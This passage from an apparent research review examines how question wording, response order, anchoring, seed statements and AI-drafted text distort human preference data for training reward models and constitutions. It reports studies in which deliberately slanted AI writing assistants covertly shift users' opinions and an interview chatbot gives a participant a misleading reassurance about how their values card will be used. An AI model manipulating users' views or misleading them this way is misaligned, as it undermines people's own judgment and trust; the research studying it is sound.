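| 1.8 | 90.9% | 21.4% | 56.2% | 0.25 |

When *d* = 0.4, the loss is negligible. When *d* = 1.8, the better response is still preferred on average, but the reward model learns only half of the real gap, and the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it.

The loss becomes a bias when *d* varies between topics. If labelers find moral questions harder than factual ones, they may rely more on position for the moral ones. With *d* = 1.8 for moral questions and 0.4 for factual ones, the reward model would record two equally large differences in quality as 0.25 and 0.48. People would then appear to care less about how a chatbot handles moral questions, when they had only found the responses harder to tell apart.

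The effect is easy to correct if the developer has recorded which response came first. Fitting *d* along with the scores recovers the full gap, and fitting it separately for each topic accounts for variation between topics. Randomizing positions without recording them protects the ranking but leaves no way to measure the effect.

### Position effects among human raters

A value of 1.8 is plausible. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 choices from programmers who saw two AI suggestions for completing their code, one above the other in random order. The programmers chose the top one 86% of the time, which corresponds to a *d* of about 1.8. Accepting the top suggestion took one key (Tab) and accepting the other took two (Shift and Tab), so convenience may explain part of this.

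Chi and colleagues doubt that the choice was automatic, because programmers took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one. But six seconds is also enough to read the top suggestion, find it acceptable and never look at the other, as satisficing predicts. They recorded the positions but did not include them in their ranking formula. The three leading models ended up within 0.07 of one another, a much smaller difference than the effect of appearing on top.

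*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused these data but kept only the cases where the programmer chose the second suggestion, because programmers who choose the first may have done little comparison. This filter probably selects more deliberate choices, but it discards most of the votes, including those of everyone who read both suggestions and rightly preferred the first. Adding a position term to the statistical model would correct for order while discarding less data.

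Position had much less effect on other raters. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in many languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average, so position can have decided only a few of them. Its raters' job was to judge responses, whereas the programmers mainly wanted to get on with their work. Developers who collect preferences from people using a product should expect a stronger effect than those who hire labelers.

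AI judges need the same check. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges comparing responses for relevance chose whichever response came first in both orders 17.9% of the time, and whichever came second 2.9%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the effect is greatest when the responses are close in quality. The formula implies this too, since position can change the likely winner only when *d* is larger than the gap.

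Randomizing the order of replies during training doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will ignore position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that trained on randomly ordered pairs and scored 94.9% on a test in which the preferred reply always came first. When the test used both orders, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because it scores each reply separately, though it still learns from choices that position may have influenced.

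### Which value statements people see first

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI each voted on only some of the statements. Early voters could see only the initial statements and those others had already added, so a statement submitted on the last day had fewer chances to collect votes, and the people who saw it had joined later. A platform also has to choose each voter's next statement, either at random or with an algorithm that picks the one likely to be most informative.

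Order effects on such a platform may be modest. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) studied a Facebook survey that asked 53 questions in random order. Moving a question from the beginning to the end shifted its average answer by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The immediately preceding question usually shifted it by less than 0.2, and these smaller effects did not hold up when the researchers split the data. The analysis covered only completed surveys, about 30% of the total, so it left out the people most likely to tire. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations could also matter in a vote, because it equals 15 percentage points on a yes/no statement that divides people evenly.

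In a second survey, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned about 12,600 people to a random question order, an order designed by a survey expert, or one that an algorithm had chosen to predict the remaining answers from as few questions as possible. In simulations with a political survey, a similar algorithm had matched the accuracy of random order with about half as many questions. Both fixed orders shifted some average answers on Facebook, again by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. But more respondents dropped out with the algorithm's order, starting at the first question. Three of its first four questions were among the five that people skipped most, probably because informative questions tend to be controversial.

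On a voting platform, people who dislike controversy might leave early, and a constitution based on the votes would then reflect the views of those who stayed. With random order, the context of a statement varies from voter to voter, so the effects of context mostly average out. An algorithm that always places a statement after the same kind of statement turns those effects into a consistent bias.

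Adaptive routing, in which the next statement depends on a person's earlier votes, can also create apparent differences between groups. Suppose that in both opinion groups, 86% of people agree with a statement when it follows an extreme one and 80% when it follows a mild one. In random order, both groups would show about 83% agreement. If the algorithm shows one group the extreme statements first and the other the mild ones, the groups will appear to differ by six points. Beck recommends random order by default and says developers should weigh the efficiency of algorithmic selection against the bias it introduces. A compromise is to let the algorithm choose most statements but insert some at random, so that developers can measure how much its choices affect the votes.

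In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants always spend several minutes explaining their own value to a chatbot before they judge whether characters in stories became wiser. A participant who has just defended curiosity, for example, may be more likely to see a move toward curiosity as wise. Researchers could test for this effect by having a random half of participants judge the stories before the interview.

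## Anchors, seed statements and drafted answers

A chatbot interview prepares participants for the stories that follow, but participants also read what the chatbot writes about them and, eventually, its draft of their own value. Psychologists use the term anchoring when something people see before answering pulls their answer toward it. Most anchoring research is about numbers, but the interfaces that collect values mainly show people text, in the form of example statements, paraphrases, drafts and stories.

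### Starting from a number

In the classic anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that are in Africa was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a later account, gives the median estimates as 45% for people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% for people who saw it stop at 10. In a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, people compared the length of the Mississippi, which is about 2,320 miles, with either 70 or 2,000 miles before estimating it. Their median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, respectively.

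Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the strength of the pull with

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchor does. It is 20/55, or 0.36, for the wheel and 1,200/1,930, or 0.62, for the river.

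Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a number that seems plausible, so they stop at the near edge of the plausible range. The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later attributed it to selective recall instead. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, people think of facts that fit a very long river, such as the number of states it passes, and those facts are still in mind when they make their estimate.

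Preferences are a harder case because they have no correct answer. In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products, such as a cordless keyboard or a bottle of wine, for a price made from the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then gave the most they would pay, with real money at stake. Those with higher digits offered more, although everyone's prices still followed a sensible order across products. A replication with 78 students and computer-generated random numbers found no significant effect for any of six products, and field experiments with real purchases found weak effects or none.

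In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tried to explain the conflict by repeating the experiment with both kinds of number, in classrooms and in the laboratory. They found clear anchoring throughout, with effects about midway in size between the earlier results, but the differences in procedure didn't explain why those results had diverged. Anchors had the largest effect when they fell within the range of prices people would plausibly pay. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw a high anchor above about 80% of those who saw a low one. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to answer well.

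Suppose a survey asks how important various values are and every slider starts at 80 instead of 50. With an index of 0.36, the ratings would rise by about 11 points. The increase matters if a developer admits every value rated above 85, but it has little effect on which value ranks first. Similarly, the students' digits changed their prices but not their order. Pairwise comparisons avoid this kind of anchoring because they record only the order.

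These effect sizes come from numeric anchors, so they don't carry over to a sentence drafted by a chatbot. But anchors work best when they are plausible and relevant, and a draft based on what someone has just said is both. Both explanations of anchoring would also apply. A participant might stop editing a draft once it becomes acceptable, or a draft that mentions loyalty might remind the participant of times they were loyal.

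### Seed statements

Pol.is needs statements for the first participants to vote on. Researchers supplied 21 of these seed statements for Collective Constitutional AI, which also showed participants what a statement should look like. Participants had to vote 30 times before writing their own, so every contributor had already read many examples. After reading several statements like "AI should be respectful", people are probably more likely to write another short, general rule than "If I describe a lump, tell me to see a doctor this week and don't list every cancer it could be." Early contributions then become examples for later participants, so the seeds could influence far more than 21 statements.

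Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the principles from this process are vague, citing one that tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". They blame the scoring, which favors statements that everyone can accept. The seeds could be a second cause. They also ran two Pol.is votes, each with 300 Americans. One reused seeds from the original study and asked for help picking rules for a chatbot. The other asked how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion, and its seeds were 25 opening messages that participants in Moral Graph Elicitation had typed to the interviewer. A difference between the results could come from the seeds or from the narrower question. Running the same question with two sets of seeds would separate these causes and show how much of a public constitution comes from its organizers.

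### A chatbot that drafts the values card

In Moral Graph Elicitation the participant speaks first, so only the question can anchor the opening message. After that, the chatbot paraphrases each answer before asking for more. In the one complete interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published, the participant began by calling abortion murder and telling the girl to do what Jesus would want. The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to see life as sacred and to believe in acting on religious teachings. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible helped the participant feel "more confident" in their decisions and more aligned with their values. The participant answered that it did help with being more confident and more aligned, which may be sincere but repeats the chatbot's words.

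Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs and attend to, among other things, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which the participant had never mentioned. The participant approved of the card only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked whether the participant was satisfied with it as it stood. The participant said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value.

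The participant's condition was a view about how an AI should treat other people, and the card shown in the transcript doesn't include it. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, since a moral graph is meant to guide a model's answers to anyone in a similar situation. Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it turned an ideological message into a personal value. The case is extreme, since the opening message was the one their software rated most ideological, but it shows that a participant can be allowed to edit a card and still fail to get it changed.

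Some of the card's wording may have come from another participant. The software drafts a card after each interview, but before showing it, searches the existing cards for one that seems to express the same value. If it finds a match, it shows the participant that card and asks how well it fits. About 97% of the 500 participants reached a card, and the final graph contains 85. If each person contributed one, about 400 people were represented by a card that began with someone else's interview. The pool starts empty, so the first participants set the wording for many who come later.

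Cards have to be merged for people to vote on shared values, and 95% of participants later said that the merged card represented them well. That figure would be more informative with a comparison. If the software had shown some people a card it classified as a different value, and 80% of them had also felt well represented, the 95% would be weak evidence that the match was right.

### Help with putting values into words

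Klingefjord and colleagues supply so much text because, in their experience, people asked about their values usually answer with goals, rules or slogans, and few would list what they attend to without help. A blank box also creates bias by favoring people who write easily. Interviewers are another way to get people to say more. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) summarizes earlier research in which flexible interviewers improved the quality of answers, but their presence also made people more likely to give socially desirable ones.

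Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The study measured how specific and relevant the answers were. Getting more specific and relevant text is useful, but it isn't evidence that the questions left people's views unchanged.

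Fixed questions are the usual protection against an interviewer's influence. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that standardized surveys keep answers comparable by giving everyone the same wording, but leave no chance to clarify. A chatbot that composes its questions as it goes lacks this protection. If a single model conducts all 500 interviews, its habits affect everyone in the same direction, whereas with fifty human interviewers, one person's habit of steering toward family and another's toward fairness would partly cancel out.

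### Editing a draft

The right to edit is the main safeguard against a bad draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works in a large British study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph. An AI model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph from one of these answers, which participants could edit to reflect their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually very slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

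Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had written. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their political views look more extreme. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI tends to do this didn't change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either.

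The AI paragraphs raised writers' apparent confidence unevenly. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. The AI paragraphs may have been the accurate ones, if readers had underestimated how strongly people felt because they wrote clumsily. That would fit the writers' own verdict, and the study uses the human paragraph as the standard without proving that it should be. But although some of the unsure writers may have been poor at expressing firm views, others were presumably unsure, and a developer reading the polished versions could no longer tell which writers were unsure. If values cards have the same effect, a hesitant participant and a committed one would submit equally assured cards.

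The model's version changed readers' impressions least when the model rewrote the writer's full paragraph. The average change across the 20 rating scales was then 4.8 points, compared with 10.5 when the model had only a numerical rating. An interview that gathers several paragraphs before drafting a card is therefore better than one that drafts from a single click. However, Röttger and colleagues studied political paragraphs, and people may scrutinize a card they discuss with a chatbot more closely than a paragraph they could simply accept.

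### Writing with an AI and changing one's mind

AI-written text can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People who saw suggestions favorable to social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and critical suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction.

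In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the posts still differed between groups among people who spent four to six minutes on them. Few participants noticed the slant, with 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's suggestions finding them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

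*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two later experiments with 2,582 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing with an assistant that favored it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words shifted. In the second, the researchers had measured opinions weeks in advance and found that individual people moved toward the assistant's position on topics such as the death penalty. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or immediately afterwards, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had used the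 assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

One explanation is that writers stop looking for ideas of their own. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed 19 people's own writing sessions to them and interviewed them. The writers spent much of their effort judging the suggestions, which often arrived before they had worked out what to say. They felt in control because they could always edit the text. In logs of 1,291 sessions, topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even in text that people had not accepted directly from the model. Some of this overlap could reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, since the model based them on what the person had already typed.

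All three studies used assistants built to argue for one side, so they show how much a slanted assistant can influence people, but not how much an ordinary interviewer does. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation is instructed to ask about participants' views, and people talk to it for several minutes before seeing a card. An unplanned slant would probably be weaker but harder to find, because nobody would know which direction to check.

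Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. An elicitation study could have participants do the same. Writing first might not stop them from preferring the AI's version, since Röttger's participants had also done so, but it would leave a record to compare with the final answer. Moral Graph Elicitation already has such a record in each participant's opening message.

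### Stories written to persuade

The "wiser" votes depend most heavily on text supplied to participants. To write a story, GPT-4 works through three questions: what the two values have in common, what the person has understood about the first one, and how that changes what they attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues present each move from one value to the other as a gain because "wiser" has a special meaning in their method, and participants shown two cards without a story might vote for the one they liked. Participants therefore learn what the question means from the same few sentences that make the case for one answer.

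They defend this by comparing it with deliberative democracy, in which citizens hear reasons before they vote. A participant who had never thought about why discipline matters may judge better after reading about the parent who turns to curiosity. Calling any change of mind an artifact would rule out learning. In their survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But citizens in a deliberation usually hear more than one side, whereas each of these stories supports a single move.

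The standardized testing experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people's opinions shifted only because they learned something. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of people who wrote with the assistant. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, the list should have changed opinions about as much, unless people read it less carefully. A story falls somewhere between the list and the assistant, since participants read it without writing anything, but it presents the argument as someone's experience.

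Klingefjord and colleagues call susceptibility to model bias an "obvious drawback" and say that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would stop GPT-4 from inventing experiences, but someone would still have to choose which real stories to show.

### Explaining a choice

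In a pairwise comparison, the supplied text is the two model-written responses, and labelers can choose only between them. Nobody mistakes the chosen response for the labeler's own words, as can happen with a values card. But when a developer asks labelers to explain a choice in their own words, they may take their reason from the responses on the screen.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method called choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other one and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu had 50 crowdworkers each compare 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's RLHF data. After four of the choices, Wu showed them only the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected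 this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

| What the explanation was based on | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response the person had actually chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
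| The person pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown a response that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But explanations like this were a minority. More explanations matched the response the person had actually chosen, which suggests that many people remembered their reasons even though they didn't report the swap. The shares are approximate because AI models did the initial sorting and it can be hard to tell which response a short comment refers to.

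Participants could also notice a swap without it counting as detected, because Wu required their explanation to say that the wrong response was showing. Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in their explanations or in a questionnaire at the end. Crowdworkers who suspect a glitch may prefer to finish the task and get paid than report it. The two responses were also often hard to rank. Participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so for many pairs there may have been little difference to remember.

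The experiment doesn't show that the choices themselves were arbitrary. Participants made each choice with both responses in view, and the swap came after the software had recorded it. Someone can pick the better of two answers for a good reason and forget a minute later which one it was. To find out whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to ask people to choose again, and the paper leaves that for future work. Nor does an ordinary labeling platform swap anyone's responses, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. (Wu's experiment on training reward models with deliberately reversed labels addresses a separate question.)

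Reasons collected after a choice are less trustworthy. In one out of five swapped trials, a person gave a specific justification for a response they had just rejected, and Wu found that explanations after undetected swaps were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and timing. A developer who turned such explanations into principles couldn't tell which ones people had invented to fit the response on the screen. Keeping both responses visible, as many professional platforms do, would prevent the most obvious mix-ups.

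AI judges can make up reasons too. Wu calmly told fifteen older models that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The resistance depended partly on the model being able to reread its own reasoning. When the first answer was only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

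Value statements can also be inaccurate, because the interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation asks people what they paid attention to in past choices, and people can be wrong about that. Wu cites a 1977 paper in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned its position. They explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. A values card could likewise give a respectable reason that had little to do with why the person made the choice.

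People seem to know their moral positions better than which of two AI responses they clicked on. When Johansson and others secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, the participants caught between a third and a half of the changes, compared with 9% in Wu's study. A values card can also be useful without explaining someone's past behavior. If someone reads "help her find people with more life experience" and wants an AI to act on it, that is informative even if they have never followed the advice themselves. A developer could check whether they want this by showing them new pairs of responses, only some of which follow the card, without mentioning the card.

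## How wording and interface effects reach the trained model

Wording, order, anchors and drafts change people's answers, but these effects reach an AI model only if they persist through training. A reward model is trained on people's choices but isn't given the question they answered. In Constitutional AI, a language model is given each principle during training, so its wording can also affect the model directly.

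### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a random share *e* of labels are the reverse of what the labeler meant. If a share *p* of people truly prefer response A to response B, the share of labels that favor A is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With an error rate of *e* = 0.2, a true preference of 70% for A appears as 62% in the labels. A's lead in the reward model's score falls from 0.85 to 0.49, though A would still lead at any error rate below 50%. The developer needs nearly three times as many labels to detect the smaller lead. If the developer knows *e*, they can invert the formula to recover the true preference, (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.70.

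A systematic error can change which response people choose more often. Suppose response A is worse than response B by 0.3 points, so people who judge them on their merits choose A 43% of the time. If A is longer and the interface makes long responses look more thorough, that might add 0.5 points to A's apparent score. People would then choose A 55% of the time. More labels would not correct this, and reinforcement learning would push the chatbot toward longer answers on every topic.

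Randomizing the order of the options turns a position effect into random error, but the effect of a question's wording stays systematic unless the developer also varies the wording across labelers.

### Training on reversed labels

Wu tested how well reward models perform when some of their training labels are randomly reversed. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in about 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic's RLHF data, then trained two small language models on them: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2, with two billion. Wu tested both models on 8,552 other comparisons with the original labels.

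The average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response halved when about 16.3% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa, and about 32.6% for Gemma-2. Accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the preferred response the higher score, fell much less. The figures for DeBERTa are:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs whose winner changed |
|---|---|---|
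| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Wu considers this a hidden failure because developers usually check accuracy, which would not reveal it. But the formula above predicts most of the effect. For close pairs, random reversals multiply the score gap by roughly 1 − 2*e*, so a 25% reversal rate should halve it, which is between the two estimates. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random reversals tend not to change that. A smaller gap is also harmless by itself, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

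The changed winners are more worrying. Reversing 10% of the labels changed the model's winner in one pair in nine, but accuracy hardly moved because new correct answers offset most of the new mistakes. Some of these changes would also occur between two models trained on identical labels with different random seeds.

To see whether the damage affects what users get, Wu ran a best-of-N test. For each of 200 prompts, another language model wrote 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then graded the pick. Picks by the uncorrupted model scored 0.335 higher than a random response. This advantage shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they chose from more responses, but this would happen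 with any reward model, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer therefore can't rely on a reward model's own scores to show that it works.

Random label errors may also strengthen a reward model's bias. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed. When half the labels were wrong, the model still tended to rank responses by length, although those labels could no longer favor long responses. A reward model may rely more on simple features of the text as the labels become less informative.

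Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what both models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This would matter a great deal for interface effects, which are most likely to decide a choice when two responses are close. The result is surprising because reversing a nearly even pair, where either label is plausible, should affect the model less than reversing a clear case, which contradicts the other data. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to learning, but that doesn't explain why reversing the clear cases did so little harm.

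A computer made all of these reversals, and none reproduced a measured wording effect or consistently favored one kind of response. The 16.3% and 32.6% are therefore not safe limits for badly worded questions, and a smaller systematic error could do more damage. The reversals were also added to errors already in Anthropic's data, which Wu puts at 10–15%, and the models tested were far smaller than the reward models companies use. A closer test would take the size and direction of a wording effect from a split ballot and reverse labels to match. Kern and colleagues came nearer to this by training tweet classifiers on labels collected with different interface layouts, rather than on artificially reversed labels.

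### Rewriting what people said

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on general rules such as "AI should be law-abiding" because Huang and colleagues found that participants understood this form more clearly. The team then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote the results to fit the template "Choose the response that...". They tried to change as little as possible, but acknowledge that each step could make the constitution a less valid record of what the public wants.

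Merging can remove a distinction that voters cared about. One statement was that the AI should "have an option" to ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user means, and another was that it should "always ask questions" to understand better what is required. The merged principle, which nobody voted on, favors a response that asks in either case. Someone who agreed only with the first statement might be annoyed by a chatbot that follows the second.

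The template also turns limits into rankings, as it did with "most respectful". Under one seed statement, the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. Under the resulting principle, the model must choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence". A refusal could then beat a well-supported answer because it provides no information. If both responses are guesses, both break the original rule, but the model must still choose one.

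Another principle is to choose the response that is most "kind, honest, objective, and helpful". It combines three statements, one of which was only about kindness. When a kind response is less honest than a blunt one, the model has to prioritize one quality over the other, and the votes don't show which one people consider more important.

Merging also affects how much each topic counts. Participants submitted ten overlapping statements about objectivity, which became four of the 75 final principles. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that an idea wouldn't gain weight because several people had submitted it without seeing the others. This is reasonable, but repetition can also be a sign that people care about an idea. If training draws one principle at random for each comparison, the number of principles on a topic determines how often that topic guides a choice. Merging the ten statements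 into one principle instead of four would have cut the weight of objectivity to about a quarter.

Language models can do this editing for much larger groups. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used GPT-4.1 to split PRISM participants' answers into principles. Software then grouped similar principles, and GPT-4.1 summarized the five closest to the center of each group. In their example, a participant asked for a friendly and uplifting AI that remembers past conversations, adding "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses" and "Always be respectful". The published list of resulting principles has no separate principle about respect. It also turns what this person didn't want to see into a rule about what AI should not provide to anyone.

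Summarizing the center of each group probably loses unusual conditions and exceptions too, since they lie furthest from what most people said. Bell and colleagues warn that their method scores principles participants have never seen, so a high score isn't evidence of public support. They recommend asking people to approve the constitution before anyone trains a model on it.

### Positive and negative principles

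In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of principle work best. They collected 185 rules from earlier constitutions, public input and psychological research on values. A language model rewrote each rule twice, first as "The assistant should..." and then as "Choose the response that...". The researchers checked the results by hand and left 88.5% unchanged. One that they corrected told the model to choose the response that "seems like a friend", when the original meant that the assistant should seem like one.

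The researchers then gave each principle to Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and had it choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations where people had already chosen. On average, its choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Positively worded principles, such as one asking for the most helpful response, matched human choices more often than negatively worded ones, such as one asking for the least aggressive. Principles about behavior, such as avoiding advice, did slightly better than principles about traits, such as reliability.

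The paper describes these differences as 27% and 5%, which makes them sound larger than they are. The figures come from odds ratios of 1.27 and 0.95, where odds are the chance of a match divided by the chance of a mismatch. If negative principles matched human choices 55% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 would mean positive ones matched about 61% of the time. From a similar baseline, the difference between traits and behaviors would be only about one percentage point.

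The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the researchers compared different principles rather than positive and negative versions of the same ones. Principles against giving financial advice and against building a relationship with the user were among the lowest scorers. They would often rule out the answer that people found more helpful, so rewording them positively might not improve their scores.

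After training, the pattern seemed to reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of them, using conversations about harmful requests. For each principle, Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's answers to 300 new requests with the starting model's answers. Eight of the ten principles on which the 58-principle model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. The researchers suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. A simpler explanation is that training on harmful requests made the model more cautious, which improves its results on principles like "least threatening" but worsens them on principles like "friendly".

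Across all 58 principles, the trained model won only 45.5% of the comparisons, so by this measure training on the constitution made it follow the constitution slightly less well. Yet it did better on safety tests, including resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The measure may be at fault, since two principles that name the same three qualities gave very different results. One is worded "most harmless, helpful, and honest" and the other "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The judge applied both to the same pairs of answers, and the trained model won 57.7% of the time under the first wording and 33.7% under the second. The model trained on 15 principles showed a similar gap, with 58.0% and 32.0%.

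This was an unplanned but nearly pure test of wording. The judge may have given most weight to the quality named first, which would favor a cautious model when the list starts with "harmless" and the original model when it starts with "helpful". The 24-point gap is larger than the difference between most of the principles the study compared.

### AI judges and the wording of instructions

Llama-3-8B is a weak judge by current standards, so its reaction to word order may not be typical. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges, including much newer ones, on 880 items. Each judge answered every item twice under each of two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers subtracted each judge's agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across wordings,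 so that ordinary inconsistency wouldn't count as a wording effect.

When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points. When they chose the better of two responses, it reduced agreement by 4.5 points, and by less than two for some recent models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Much of the difference comes from the number of possible answers, because a five-point scale leaves more room for small shifts. Reducing the ratings to high or low cut the loss to 7.4 points. Constitutional AI uses choices between two responses, which is the more stable format.

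However, these instructions were only to choose the better response, without a principle to apply. A long or vague principle leaves more to interpretation. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) comes closer because it changed the safety policy that judges had to apply. When the policy became more lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. But the judges also changed verdicts when the policy was reworded but kept the same meaning. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, but ten questions are too few to estimate how common this is.

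Judges can also miss a real change in meaning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model reversed the criteria for grading answers to health questions but left the answers unchanged. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Not every verdict should have changed, since a muddled answer can fail both a criterion and its reversal, but these rates are very low. Kyrychenko and colleagues found something similar when they tested their own judge on 50 hand-written examples. It picked the intended response 90.0% of the time with the right principle and 77.1% of the time with one written for a different question. They explain that many principles also fit other questions, but it is equally possible that the judge mostly chose whichever response seemed better in general.

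Training with a judge like this would produce much the same model from quite different constitutions, and a developer might conclude that the public's values agree with the company's. If the judge instead overreacted to wording, two groups that want the same thing but phrase it differently would get different models.

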